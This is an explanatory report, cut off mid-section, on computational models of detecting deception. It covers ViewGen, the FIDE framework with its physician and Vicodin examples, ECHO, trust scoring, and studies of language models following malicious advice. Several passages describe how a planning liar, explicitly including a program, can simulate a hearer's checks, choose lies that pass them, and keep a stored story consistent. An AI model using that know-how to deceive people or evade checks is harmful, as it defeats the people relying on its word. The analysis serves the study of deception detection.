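The two researchers considered their definition of deception too strict for all but the simplest cases. It requires ViewGen to have accurate information about what the speaker really believes before the speaker says anything, which it usually won't have. They mainly used the definition to rule out deception when a cooperative speaker was implying something.

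Irony is easier to recognise than a lie because the speaker helps the hearer. Simon wants ViewGen to see that he doesn't believe what he says, so he relies on facts that they both know. A liar doesn't help, so the hearer has to work out the liar's plan without cooperation, a task researchers call keyhole recognition.

A deceiver may also spread the deception over several utterances, while the test applies to the conditions of a single speech act. David could first establish another proposition that makes his main lie seem well founded. He could also take control of the conversation and steer it away from the subject he wants to mislead ViewGen about.

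### A lie to a hearer with no opinion

Now suppose ViewGen has no beliefs about where Mark is or what David knows about Mark's location. Mark is in the next room, and David has just spoken to him. David says, "Mark isn't here."

1. ViewGen tries to ascribe the belief to David. Nothing contradicts it, so B(V, B(David, p)) goes through.
2. It tries to ascribe the goal. This also succeeds, giving B(V, G(David, B(V, p))).
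3. It considers whether to accept p. It thinks that David believes p, it has no contrary belief of its own, and it considers him trustworthy. It therefore adds B(V, p).

A contradiction never makes ViewGen check whether David is lying. If it didn't treat David as trustworthy, it would stop at step 2 and not accept his claim about Mark. But it would still record that David believes the claim, because the rule for ascribing beliefs to a speaker doesn't depend on trust.

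Because of this record, ViewGen may fail to recognise David's lie even after correcting its own belief. Suppose it later detects Mark in the next room and replaces p with not p. It now holds B(V, not p) and B(V, B(David, p)), which is the pattern for an honest mistake. It can't ascribe its new belief to David by default, because his earlier statement counts as contrary evidence. If he repeats the lie, ViewGen will again treat him as mistaken and may try to correct him.

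To reach a different conclusion, the program would have to detect that its only evidence for what David believes is his own word, and then stop attributing that belief to him. Ballim and colleagues acknowledged that ViewGen did not yet handle beliefs that depend on other beliefs in this way.

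## How can a hearer use a speaker's possible motives?

In ViewGen, a hearer could recognise a lie only if it already knew what the speaker really believed. Hearers seldom know that, but they often know what a speaker stands to gain. Bridewell and Isaac's *Recognizing Deception* (2011) proposed a framework in which the speaker's possible gain helps the hearer explain a contradiction. The framework keeps ViewGen's nested viewpoints and default inheritance of beliefs, and gives each agent separate stores for beliefs, goals and intentions. Each stored item has tags, one of which records its source, so a hearer who becomes suspicious can find everything that depends on what the speaker said. This was not possible in ViewGen.

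### A patient asks for Vicodin

In their main example, a patient in an emergency department complains of a terrible headache. The physician asks whether he has tried a pain reliever such as Tylenol. The patient replies that he is allergic to it and adds that Vicodin helped last time.

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, and Vicodin combines acetaminophen with hydrocodone, a narcotic. Someone allergic to Tylenol should therefore react to Vicodin too, yet the patient says Vicodin helped him. He may be an addict who wants the narcotic and doesn't know the tablet also contains acetaminophen.

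Bridewell and Isaac work through the dialogue with three physicians, who differ in how far they trust him. The naive physician believes everything she hears:

1. She believes that he has a headache, and she has the goal of treating him.
2. She believes that he is allergic to Tylenol.
3. She believes that Vicodin works for him, and forms the intention of giving him some.
4. From what she knows about the ingredients, she infers that he is allergic to Vicodin. This contradicts her belief that it works for him.

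The contradiction depends on a rule that a drug can't both help a patient and cause an allergic reaction. This rule is a simplification, since a tablet could relieve a headache and still cause a rash. The physician has to resolve the contradiction in her beliefs before she acts, and might offer ibuprofen to be safe. This keeps the narcotic from the patient, but only by luck. She has no model of his mind, so she can't reason about why he said what he did.

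The sceptical physician has spoken to a nurse, who warned her that the patient is an addict and often comes in for narcotics. She accepts none of his statements. She stores each of them as something he wants her to believe. With S for the patient and H for the physician, his complaint becomes:

B(H, G(S, B(H, S has a headache)))

The physician adds the patient's other claims to the same nested model, which describes her as he would like her to be. Using her own medical knowledge, she reasons within this model and finds that a physician who believed all this would give him Vicodin. Mary would have needed the same kind of reasoning to see through John's story about Robert Redford.

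However, the sceptic would be just as guarded with an honest patient, because her suspicion came from the nurse and nothing in the dialogue could change it.

### From trust to suspicion

The adaptive physician begins by trusting the patient and runs into the same contradiction as the naive one. She can give up one of the conflicting beliefs, change her intention, or treat the patient as a deceiver. Bridewell and Isaac use motives to decide when she should treat him as a deceiver. They assume that people lie because they have ulterior motives, and that a speaker may have one if several unrelated goals could explain what he says. A patient who asks for Vicodin may want pain relief, but he may also want intoxication, which Tylenol can't provide.

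Her revision then goes as follows:

1. She notices that "allergic to Vicodin" contradicts "Vicodin works for him".
2. She looks for a goal other than pain relief that would explain the request, and finds intoxication.
3. She moves everything that rests on the patient's word, including her intention to give him Vicodin, into the model of what he wants her to believe. Her goal of treating him stays where it is, because it comes from her job and not from anything he said.
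4. She ascribes the motive to him: B(H, G(S, S is intoxicated)).
5. She deletes the inferred allergy to Vicodin from the nested model. He can hardly have wanted her to draw that conclusion.
6. She concludes that he is seeking drugs. Since she still wants to treat him, she decides to recommend a rehabilitation clinic.

The hearer looks for repairs because she has found a contradiction, and she uses the speaker's possible motive only to help choose among them. Bridewell and Isaac warn that a possible ulterior motive is not enough to detect deception, because a system that acted on that alone would seem paranoid or accusatory.

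Step 3 removes too much. An addict can have a headache, but after the revision the physician no longer believes this patient has one, and the referral does nothing to treat it. Isaac and Bridewell noted in 2014 that a patient who wants Vicodin for illicit purposes may also be in severe pain.

### Advil, Motrin and a healthy child

Now suppose the patient says that he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin helped last time. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so his claims conflict in the same way. But neither drug contains a narcotic, and the physician finds no goal beyond pain relief that would explain why he prefers Motrin. She can conclude that he has misremembered an allergic reaction or mixed up the names.

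An honest patient could be just as confused about Tylenol and Vicodin, and the adaptive physician would send him to a rehabilitation clinic for it. The two dialogues differ only in what a lying patient could gain from the second drug. That makes deception a better explanation in the first case than in the second, but doesn't rule out a mistake in either. Bridewell and Isaac acknowledged that telling deception from a mistake remains difficult. The physician could try telling the patient that Vicodin contains the same ingredient as Tylenol. A patient with a real allergy would have good reason to welcome the warning.

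In another case, the speaker has no visible motive. A mother tells a physician that her daughter has chronic sinus problems, constant drainage and headaches, and has seen three doctors and had two operations. The physician examines the girl and finds her well, but the mother insists that the girl is ill and asks for an X-ray. The mother has invented the illness, a form of abuse that doctors call fabricated or induced illness, or Münchausen by proxy.

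The examination contradicts the mother, but the physician assumes that she wants a healthy child, as most parents do. With no ulterior motive to suggest deception, the physician keeps her own findings and stores the mother's claims separately, as she might if two reliable sources disagreed. She then reasons from what the mother wants:

1. The child is well.
2. The mother insists that she is not, and wants an X-ray.
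3. The mother therefore wants an unnecessary test.
4. A parent who seeks unnecessary tests for a child may have this condition.
5. If she does, she has been deceiving the physician about the symptoms.

The first three steps require no judgement about whether the mother is honest. The physician had to suspect the addict of deception before making her diagnosis, but here the diagnosis comes first. The physician still doesn't know why the mother does it. Bridewell and Isaac suggest a psychological need, and argue that knowing some ulterior motive exists may be enough to respond sensibly.

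The first step is the weak point. A child with occasional headaches can look well in a consulting room, and a parent who had seen the headaches would also insist that the child had them. Bridewell and Isaac say that persistent disagreement alone doesn't show deception and that a false accusation is harmful. In 2014 they still listed this case among those they could not fully represent, partly because the parents don't know their own motive.

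### Truthfulness as a goal that can lose

The 2014 framework has the name FIDE, short for Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities. It includes a special goal, T, which is to assert only what one believes. Isaac and Bridewell call T an ethical goal. Every agent has it by default, but other goals can defeat it. T therefore works like the sincerity assumption, except that a program can withdraw it for a particular speaker. If X is the goal of selling the car and Sam ranks it above T, FIDE represents this as:

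G(Sam, defeat(X, T))

X is then an ulterior motive. It need not be secret, since everyone knows that a seller wants to sell, and it need not lead Sam to lie. If the gearbox is sound, telling the truth serves both goals. X is still an ulterior motive because Sam would be willing to lie if the truth didn't help.

In a later blog post, *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac treat truthfulness as one of several norms that can conflict, along with politeness, brevity and relevance. In their example, Will asks if he is a great singer, and his friend Alistair says he is the best. The judges of a talent show later laugh at Will until they cry. Either Alistair can't tell good singing from bad, or he put friendship above the truth. If he has shown good taste in music before, a polite lie is the better explanation. Bridewell and Isaac reserve "deception proper" for cases where some further goal,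 such as selling a car, takes priority over the norms.

The definition is hard for a hearer to apply because it depends on how the speaker ranks his goals. Hana knows that Sam wants to sell the car, but an honest seller wants that too and ranks telling the truth higher. Honest and dishonest sellers behave differently only when the truth would lose them the sale. To learn Sam's ranking from his past behaviour, Hana would have to know what he said on such an occasion and what he believed at the time.

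### Pratt at the water cooler

FIDE's classification covers cases where the hearer believes p and the speaker asserts the opposite. Isaac and Bridewell illustrate this with an office conversation in which Jones mentions that Smith is about to become a vice-president. Pratt replies that this is what you get for flattering old Bartleby, who owns the firm. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion (p). How he should classify Pratt's remark depends on what he thinks Pratt believes and on whether Pratt has an ulterior motive.

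| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| p | Lying: Pratt wants to start a rivalry between Jones and Smith, and get promoted himself | Misspeaking |
| Neither p nor not p | Bullshit: he wants to seem well informed | Ignorance: he is fishing for what Jones knows |
| not p | Paltering | False belief: he has misread conversations between Smith and Bartleby |

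If Pratt is mistaken or ignorant, Jones can give him evidence that Smith deserved the job. If Pratt is bullshitting, Jones has little reason to give him evidence, because Pratt only wants to keep his story consistent. If Pratt is lying, Jones should find out why.

Isaac and Bridewell's own table has nine rows, because it also distinguishes what Pratt might think Jones believes. This affects only pandering, which means saying what the hearer wants to hear. If Jones thinks that Pratt takes him to believe not p, pandering becomes a possible explanation whenever there is an ulterior motive. They also give a more exact analysis, in which Pratt thinks that Jones wants him to share a belief:

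B(Jones, B(Pratt, G(Jones, B(Pratt, not p))))

A politician who praises Michigan's trees at a fundraiser in Detroit is pandering if he does it because he thinks the audience wants him to admire them. This is true whether or not he or anyone in the audience admires them.

Pandering and lying each have a recognisable pattern of beliefs and goals, but bullshit does not. FIDE can record only that Pratt has no view on p and that some unidentified goal of his outranks T.

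The table's entry for paltering does not quite fit the example. According to the table, Pratt asserts not p and believes it. But in Isaac and Bridewell's explanation, he knows that Smith earned the promotion. He truthfully asserts that Smith flattered Bartleby and hopes Jones will infer the rest. Isaac and Bridewell accept that the literal and implied meanings must differ here, so the table needs a different proposition for this one case. Otherwise it would classify Pratt as paltering if he sincerely thought that Smith had flattered his way to the top and said so to make trouble. That would be malicious, but Pratt would not be trying to make Jones believe anything he himself thought false.

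### Six steps to a classification

Isaac and Bridewell end with a rough procedure for reaching one of these classifications. Suppose, for example, that Pratt is Jones's manager, wanted the vice-presidency himself, and sat on the panel that assessed Smith.

1. Leave out any categories that the context allows you to ignore. Jones sets aside misspeaking, ignorance and paltering.
2. Decide how much detail your next action requires. Jones could ignore a deceptive remark from a colleague of his own rank. Since Pratt is his manager, he needs to distinguish a lie, which may be a hint about how Pratt expects him to behave, from mere bullshit.
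3. Check for a distinctive pattern, such as the one for pandering. Jones has no sign that Pratt thinks he resents Smith.
4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive. Pratt lost the job to Smith, so he may well have one.
5. Ask what the speaker believes about p. Pratt was on the panel and saw the evidence, so he probably believes p. If Jones accepts both answers, he should classify the remark as a lie.
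6. If the result is still too vague to act on, suppose a motive or a belief, whichever is missing, and return to step 3. Jones doesn't need to.

Jones reached an answer because the example gave him evidence about both the speaker's motive and belief. In Isaac and Bridewell's own examples, he has evidence about one and looks for the other. If he knows that Pratt puts sowing strife above telling the truth, he only has to find out whether Pratt has any evidence of favouritism. If Pratt was away for the past month and can't know why Smith was promoted, Jones only has to work out what Pratt might want. Context can also narrow the search, since bullshit may be as common as lying at a water cooler but is unlikely from a witness in court.

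If Jones knows nothing about Pratt, he has to make an assumption at step 6, and that assumption largely determines his conclusion. If he assumes a motive, he will arrive at one of the deceptive categories. If he assumes that Pratt believes not p, he will conclude that Pratt is mistaken, since he has already set paltering aside. The recipe has no step for testing the assumption, and Isaac and Bridewell described it as far from a well-defined computational procedure.

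### Represented, but not yet inferred

The 2011 paper contains diagrams of the physician's mental state at successive points in the dialogue. Bridewell and Isaac left implementing the framework and connecting it to an inference system for future work. FIDE represents a hearer's view of a speaker at a single moment. Isaac and Bridewell said that choosing particular inference rules was outside their scope. They showed that a program could store the difference between a liar, a bullshitter and someone who is mistaken. They did not test a procedure in either paper for working out which of these a speaker is, or report how many lies it would catch and how many honest speakers it would wrongly flag.

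They did have a candidate for the missing part, a program called AbRA. *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference* (Bridewell and Langley, 2011) describes how AbRA performs abduction, which means reasoning from observations to something that would explain them. The program picks one of its current beliefs, finds the rules that mention it, and applies the rule that best fits what it already believes. It then assumes whatever else the rule requires.

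Suppose AbRA has observed that Ann has a fever. It has a rule for flu (fever and cough), one for food poisoning (fever and vomiting) and one for lung cancer (cough and yellow teeth). Each rule breaks down into five statements, including the diagnosis. The observations match two of the five for flu and for food poisoning, but only one for lung cancer. AbRA therefore prefers flu or food poisoning. To choose between these two, it can look for links to its other beliefs. If it chooses flu, it assumes that Ann also has a cough, which has not been observed.

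A hearer could assume a motive in the same way. The patient's wish to get intoxicated, like Ann's cough, would be an unobserved part of an explanation that fits what the hearer has observed. Bridewell and Langley mention inferring other people's beliefs, goals and intentions as one use for such assumptions. But AbRA builds a single explanation step by step and does not compare complete alternative explanations. If it first assumed that the patient was confused about drug names, it might keep fitting his later statements into that explanation.

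### A patient who knows the ingredients

The adaptive physician became suspicious only because of the particular allergy the patient claimed. In a variation made up for this report, the patient says that he is allergic to Advil, that Tylenol did nothing for his last headache, and that Vicodin helped. Advil and Vicodin share no ingredient, and the hydrocodone in Vicodin could well help where acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, had failed on its own.

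1. The physician believes all three claims, and forms the intention of giving him Vicodin.
2. She considers what follows from them. An allergy to ibuprofen implies nothing about Vicodin, so she finds no contradiction.
3. She has no reason to revise her beliefs, so she never looks for a motive.
4. She prescribes the Vicodin.

Vicodin would satisfy a wish for intoxication exactly as before. The table compares this version with the three originals.

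| What the speaker says | Contradiction | Possible ulterior motive | Physician's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to Tylenol, Vicodin helped | Yes | Intoxication | Deception |
| Allergic to Advil, Motrin helped | Yes | None | Honest error |
| The child is ill, despite the examination | Yes | None that she can identify | Disagreement at first, deception only after the diagnosis |
| Allergic to Advil, Tylenol failed, Vicodin helped (constructed) | No | Intoxication | He is telling the truth |

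FIDE's table doesn't help her either, because it applies when a speaker contradicts something the hearer believes, and she had no opinion about his allergies before he mentioned them. By Bridewell and Isaac's caution, his possible motive is not enough for her to accuse him.

Some invented figures show why this caution is reasonable. Suppose that 5% of patients who report a headache do so only to get narcotics, that all of these ask for Vicodin by name, and that 10% of the honest patients do too. A request for Vicodin then raises the probability that a patient is seeking drugs from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. If the physician accused everyone who asked, she would be wrong about two times in three. But she would also be wrong to ignore a request that makes drug-seeking about seven times as likely. The 2011 framework has no intermediate response, because it uses the motive only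 when there is a contradiction.

Real physicians respond to a merely possible motive, though cautiously. Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, showed 192 primary care physicians videos of actors playing patients with symptoms of sciatica. In half the videos, the patient said a spouse's leftover oxycodone, a narcotic, had worked amazingly well. In the other half, the patient just asked for help with the pain. Of the physicians who saw the first version, 21% included drug-seeking among the possible diagnoses, compared with 3% of those who saw the second.

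Of 95 physicians interviewed after watching a patient request oxycodone on video, 52 brought up drug-seeking, but only two decided it was the most likely explanation. Of the other 50, 34 said that the patient seemed truthful or that the story fitted. Suspicion also had little effect on treatment. Among physicians who had listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, 61% would have prescribed some narcotic, compared with 60% of the rest. Some planned to give a few days' supply while they waited for a scan or examined the patient, which let them treat the pain while gathering evidence. Fischer and colleagues had not designed the videos mainly to portray drug seekers, so the results don't show whether the physicians were too trusting.

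Suspicion can hurt a speaker even if nobody accuses them. In *Patient Experiences of Access, Stigma, and Trust*, people with chronic pain recall realising that staff had begun to treat them as suspects. One man noticed when the questions changed from where his pain was to who else was prescribing for him. That is a sensible question for a physician who wants to check a patient's motive, and he understood why she might ask it.

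### Learning a motive from repeated advice

A hearer who deals with the same speaker repeatedly can estimate the speaker's intentions without waiting for a contradiction. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu (2025) found that language models have a basic sensitivity to other people's motives, but concluded that they would need to improve before this carried over to unfamiliar real-world settings.

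*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks such as choosing the best of several online offers while avoiding a scam. A separate model gave them advice, and they were not told whether it was meant to help or to harm. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by an average of 41 percentage points, from about 70%. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious advice negative ratings on average, so they often followed advice that they could identify as bad.

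Robinson and colleagues therefore added a procedure that uses the ratings to update a Bayesian estimate of how useful the adviser is. It then compares this estimate with the model's own ability at the task to determine whether to follow the advice. This helped the models return to the level of success they had without advice, while keeping most of the benefit of good advice. The procedure works without identifying a particular motive, but the model must be able to judge the advice independently, for instance by reading the listing or the code. The physician can't inspect a headache this way, and most of what she knows about it comes from the patient.

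## Why can a story that passes every check still be a lie?

The patient who claimed an allergy to Advil got his Vicodin because his story contained no contradiction, and an honest patient could have told the same story. How much such a story should reassure a hearer depends on what her checks test for.

### Four checks

Let A be everything Sam says about his car, and K everything Hana already accepts.

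| Check | What it computes | An account that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the account | Whether all of A could be true together | "I've had it since 2015", and later "I bought it last spring" |
| Conflict with the hearer's beliefs | Whether A and K could all be true together | "The gearbox is sound", after a mechanic has told her that it slips |
| Prior probability | How probable Hana would have thought A before Sam spoke | "The gearbox came out of a racing car" |
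| Standing of the source | How much Sam knows about the subject, and how honest he has been before | Anything he says, if he lied to her last week |

The first two are coherence checks and give a yes or a no. The third is a plausibility check and gives a number, which Hana has to compare with a threshold. She can't use the same threshold for every account, because each added detail makes an account less probable, and a vague seller isn't necessarily more honest than a detailed one. If she gives each of ten unrelated details a probability of 0.9, the account has a probability of 0.35. An account with two such details has a probability of 0.81.

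The checks, like the default rules for speech acts, don't use B(S, p), Sam's own belief about the gearbox. So an honest seller with the same history who used the same words would get the same four results.

### Weighing explanations with ECHO

Hana could also weigh the whole situation instead of applying the checks one at a time. The philosopher Paul Thagard wrote a program called ECHO for this kind of judgement. Thagard, in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, presents it as a way of computing which propositions hang together best as explanations. ECHO has reconstructed Lavoisier's case for oxygen and Darwin's case for evolution, as well as legal arguments. It works as follows:

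1. Each proposition has a unit with an activation between −1 and 1, which starts near 0.
2. An excitatory link joins a hypothesis to each piece of evidence that it explains, so that each raises the other's activation. If an explanation needs two hypotheses, they share the weight of the link. This favours explanations that assume less.
3. An inhibitory link joins propositions that contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence.
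4. A special unit, whose activation stays at 1, supports the observations.
5. The program updates all the units again and again until they stop changing. It accepts propositions whose activation is positive and rejects those whose activation is negative.

To update a unit's activation, a, ECHO multiplies the activation of each neighbouring unit by the weight of its link and adds up the results to get n. If n is positive, the new activation is a(1 − d) + n(1 − a), where d is a decay rate. If n is negative, the last term becomes n(a + 1).

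Suppose Hana has heard a noise and Sam has blamed a loose exhaust. Her network contains two observations, the noise and Sam's statement. A loose exhaust would explain both, since an honest seller would mention it, but a faulty gearbox would explain only the noise. With excitatory weights of 0.04, an inhibitory weight of −0.06 and a decay rate of 0.05, ECHO accepts the loose exhaust and rejects the faulty gearbox.

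This network leaves out what Sam might be trying to do. In *Adversarial Problem Solving*, Thagard (1992) used explanatory coherence to model an opponent, including the opponent's model of the agent he faces. Hana can similarly add the hypothesis that Sam wants to hide a fault and expects her to believe him about the exhaust. This hypothesis and the hypothesis that the gearbox is faulty together also explain his remark. The table shows where the activations settle without the added hypothesis, with it, and with it when Sam also refuses to let a mechanic look at the car.

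| What the network contains | Loose exhaust | Faulty gearbox | Sam is hiding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise and Sam's remark | 0.51 | −0.17 | not included |
| The same, with the possible motive | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The same, with the refusal | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

In the second row, Hana no longer dismisses the gearbox, but she still prefers Sam's explanation because it needs only one assumption. She changes her mind in the third row because only deception explains Sam's refusal. If he had said that another buyer was coming in an hour, the refusal would also have had an innocent explanation and would have been weaker evidence of deception.

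Hana or her programmer has to think of the motive and specify what it would explain, because ECHO doesn't generate hypotheses. Sam can use the program too, if he can guess what her network contains. He can add each remark he is considering to a copy of the network and choose the one that gives the faulty-gearbox hypothesis the lowest activation.

### Grading the source

Other models grade a message mainly by who sent it. da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2016), in *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, combine two scores between 0 and 1:

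acceptance = the lower of credibility and trust

A claim's credibility depends on how competent the speaker and listener are in the subject. If Hana knows no more than Sam about a subject and has no evidence against his claim, its credibility equals how competent she believes he is. For the state of his own car, this might be 0.9. If she knows more than he does, the claim's credibility can't exceed 1 minus her own competence, unless she already believes it more strongly than that. Suppose she used to repair gearboxes and has a competence of 0.8, while Sam's is 0.3. If he tells her that this model of car always makes that noise, the claim's credibility is at most 0.2.

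Trust depends on the source's goals and character. The hearer considers whether the source's success would guarantee her own, rule it out or do neither. She also considers eight types of character, which da Costa Pereira and colleagues adapted from the economist Carlo Cipolla's theory of human stupidity. The types differ in whether the source acts rationally, whether he harms others, and whether his actions affect himself more than other people.

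Hana may not know which type Sam is, so she gives each type a degree of possibility. A degree of 1 means that the type fits everything she knows, and 0 means that she has ruled it out. For each type, she takes the higher of two numbers: the trust that this type deserves, and 1 minus its possibility. Her trust in Sam is the lowest result. Suppose she has ruled out all but two types:

- A fair dealer deserves a trust of 1 and is fully possible, which gives max(1, 0) = 1.
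- A cheat deserves a trust of 0 and has a possibility of 0.3, which gives max(0, 0.7) = 0.7.

Her trust in him is therefore 0.7. His credibility is 0.9, so she accepts his statement about the gearbox to degree 0.7, the lower of the two scores. Showing more expertise would not help Sam, because it would not raise her trust. He needs to make it seem less possible that he is a cheat.

If Hana knows nothing about Sam, the rule sets her trust in him to 0, because it is equally possible that he is a cheat or a fair dealer. She then accepts nothing he tells her that depends on trust, even if he is honest. To trust him, she needs past dealings, recommendations or a reputation, and a patient deceiver can acquire all of these.

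Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2014), in *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, add feedback from the quality of a message to the hearer's opinion of its source. She must decide how much to change her view of his competence and how much to change her view of his sincerity. If Hana finds that Sam was wrong about the tyres, she has to decide whether he didn't know or didn't care. A liar gains if she blames his competence, because she will still think him sincere. He can also improve her opinion of both by telling the truth whenever she can check it and lying only when she can't.

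### Why passing says little

The case against relying on such checks has five steps:

1. A check gives evidence about lying only if liars and honest speakers pass it at different rates.
2. Its result depends on the speaker's words and history and on the hearer's beliefs, not on what the speaker thinks is true.
3. A planner with a good model of the hearer can therefore run her checks on each possible message and discard those that would fail. Mouth of Truth already did part of this by weighing plausibility and safety.
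4. When the hearer has no settled view on a subject, some false account will usually pass.
5. A liar who plans in this way will pass about as often as an honest speaker, so a pass says little about whether he is lying.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how well Sam can model Hana, and the fourth on how little she knows about the car. If she knows enough, perhaps no useful lie will pass, and he will have to keep quiet or tell the truth.

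Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 sellers lie about the car, and that 90% of the 800 honest accounts pass Hana's checks, giving 720 honest passes. If 40% of the liars also pass, 80 of the 800 passes are lies. If 95% of them pass, 190 of the 910 passes are lies.

| Share of lies that pass | Chance of a lie after a pass | Chance of a lie after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 60% |
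| 95% | 21% | 11% |

Before the check, there was a 20% chance that any one seller was lying. If the liars are careless, passing the check halves that chance. If they are careful, passing barely changes it, and failing makes a lie *less* likely, because honest sellers report what happened even when it sounds odd. An honest seller might report that a fifteen-year-old car has only 12,000 miles on it because it stood in a barn, while a careful liar would have chosen a more ordinary mileage.

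Some real liars will be more careful than others. If half are careless and half are careful, 135 of the 200 lies pass, and a story that passes has a 16% chance of being a lie. The check is still worth making, but 95 of those 135 lies come from the careful liars, who know best what Hana expects.

A liar doesn't need much computation to move from the first row of the table to the second. Suppose any one false account has a 40% chance of passing, and Sam can predict Hana's verdict perfectly. If Sam has k independent accounts to choose from, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.6^k, which is 78% for three accounts and 95% for six.

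Predicting whether an account will pass is harder. If Sam's predictions are right only 80% of the time, the probability that an account he expects to pass will do so is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. Generating a thousand more accounts won't improve this, because he judges them all with the same accuracy. The chance that an account that passes is a lie is then 17%. Sam is limited by how well he knows Hana, and the best replies to the argument rely on this.

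### Is distorted reasoning harder to hide than wording?

In *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, Li and Santos (2012) argue that detection should focus on how a speaker reasons. A liar can easily choose careful words, but starts from the conclusion and adjusts other claims to fit it. Li and Santos expect this to leave traces, because the liar's real beliefs still influence the claims left unadjusted. To hide these traces, the liar would have to consider what the hearer thinks about the liar's intentions, which takes more mental effort.

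They tested the idea on a story from a Hong Kong television drama in which a celebrity falsely accuses a man of rape. They built a belief network of 16 propositions for her and another for a genuine victim. The networks had the same conditional probabilities and differed in only two starting probabilities, one of which concerned whether the man was new to the party club. To produce the false story, the program added the accusation to the celebrity's network as if it were evidence, then inferred the other propositions.

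Li and Santos compared the story with two standards. The first was what the celebrity herself would normally believe, which they predicted from simulated agents whose past answers had agreed with hers. They used 29 honest agents, made by slightly altering the two networks, and 100 earlier rounds in which nobody lied. The false story changed nine of the celebrity's beliefs, and eight of them differed from the prediction by more than three standard deviations.

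The second standard was what honest people who reached the same conclusion would believe. None of the nine beliefs that the celebrity had changed differed from it by as much as one standard deviation. The two claims that stood out most were ones she had not changed. For example, she said that the man had drugged her, but still treated him as a newcomer to the club, who would hardly know where to get drugs.

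A third measure was whether the changed claims supported the conclusion. Six out of seven did, compared with none out of three in a story to which Li and Santos had added random errors. This helps to distinguish a lie from a muddled account, but not from the truth, because a genuine victim's statements also support her accusation.

The experiment simulated only one liar, and she made a mistake that a better planner could avoid. If she had also changed the two starting probabilities, her network would have been identical to the genuine victim's and produced the same story. Li and Santos accept that a liar and an honest speaker can in principle reason to exactly the same result, but they doubt that this happens in practice because the two have different beliefs. However, a program can store a complete second set of beliefs and reason from that, so the extra mental effort of lying is a much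 weaker obstacle for a program than for a person.

Comparing a story with what the speaker said in the past still works, because even a perfect imitation of an honest victim would differ from what the celebrity used to say. But this requires a record of the speaker's honest answers on related subjects, which Hana doesn't have for Sam because they have just met. The comparison would also flag someone who had sincerely changed her mind.

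### Does a lie get harder to maintain?

A liar who answers more questions has more answers to keep consistent. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and forty answers form 780. If a person who improvises has a 0.5% chance of contradicting himself in any one pair, and the pairs are independent, he gets through ten answers without a contradiction 80% of the time, but through forty only 2% of the time. Long questioning could therefore be effective against human liars.

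Theory also gives reason to expect difficulty. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* describes coherence as the problem of satisfying as many positive and negative constraints as possible. It explains that, under widely held assumptions, no efficient procedure solves every such problem exactly, although several approximate methods work well.

But Sam's story only has to be consistent, not as coherent as possible. He can start with a real car he knows well, suppose its gearbox is sound, and work out once what else would be different. If he writes the result down and answers every question from it, his answers will stay consistent however many he gives. A program with enough memory can do this easily. Hana's task is harder because she has to find a contradiction among answers she hears one at a time.

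More questions can still expose Sam in another way, because each false answer might contradict an outside fact that Hana knows and he hasn't allowed for. If each has an independent 3% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one contradiction after twenty false answers is 46%. Remembering his own story won't protect him from that, but he can reduce the risk by lying as little as possible. With only two false answers, it is 6%.

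### Asking someone else

Suppose Sam says a garage serviced the car in March, and there is a 20% chance he is lying. Hana calls the garage. If the owner would confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a confirmation reduces the chance of a lie to under 3%. Sam's skill with words doesn't affect this result, because the confirmation comes from the owner.

If the number belongs to Sam's brother, who would confirm anything, the chance stays at 20%, and it would stay there even if ten people like him confirmed the story. Agreement between independent witnesses makes a claim more probable only if each of them is more likely to say it when it is true than when it is false.

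Two lying witnesses who haven't agreed on a story may give themselves away over details. If each must invent an answer to a question with ten equally likely answers, they will agree by chance one time in ten, and on three such questions one time in a thousand. People can rehearse but may not think of every question, whereas two programs that read from the same stored account will agree even on details that neither has mentioned before. Witnesses therefore help against a powerful deceiver only if they can't coordinate with him and have their own access to the facts. It also helps if Hana chooses them herself.

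### What Sam doesn't know that Hana knows

Hana may have a service record that Sam doesn't know about. Suppose it would contradict 50% of lies and, because of clerical errors, 2% of true accounts. Among the 1,000 sellers, it contradicts 100 of the 200 liars and 16 of the 800 honest ones. The chance that Sam is lying therefore rises from 20% to 86% if the record contradicts him, and falls to 11% if it doesn't.

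This also works against careful liars, because Sam can't check his story against evidence he doesn't know exists. If he learns of the record before he speaks, he will choose a lie that fits it. The record might then contradict only 2% of lies, the same rate as for true accounts, and Hana would learn nothing by comparing his account with it. So she should ask about the servicing before she mentions the record.

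If Sam does learn of the record, he can no longer lie about anything it covers. He could also guess which other records the buyer might obtain and avoid any claim they could refute. More computation would let him consider more possibilities, but he still couldn't be sure which documents she had. His safest course would be to say less, though he might then seem evasive.

### Noticing a deceiver that the hearer can't model

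Hana could at least imagine that Sam was hiding a fault. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026; ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) considers a hearer that can't represent the deceiver's plan at all. Its agents reason about one another to a limited depth. An agent at level −1 only reacts to what happens. A level 0 agent assumes that others are at level −1, and a level 1 agent assumes that others are at level 0. No agent can correctly model one that reasons more deeply than it does, so a level 0 agent can't consider the hypothesis that its opponent is manipulating its beliefs.

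In the main experiment, the deceiver misleads through its actions rather than its words. Two agents play twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

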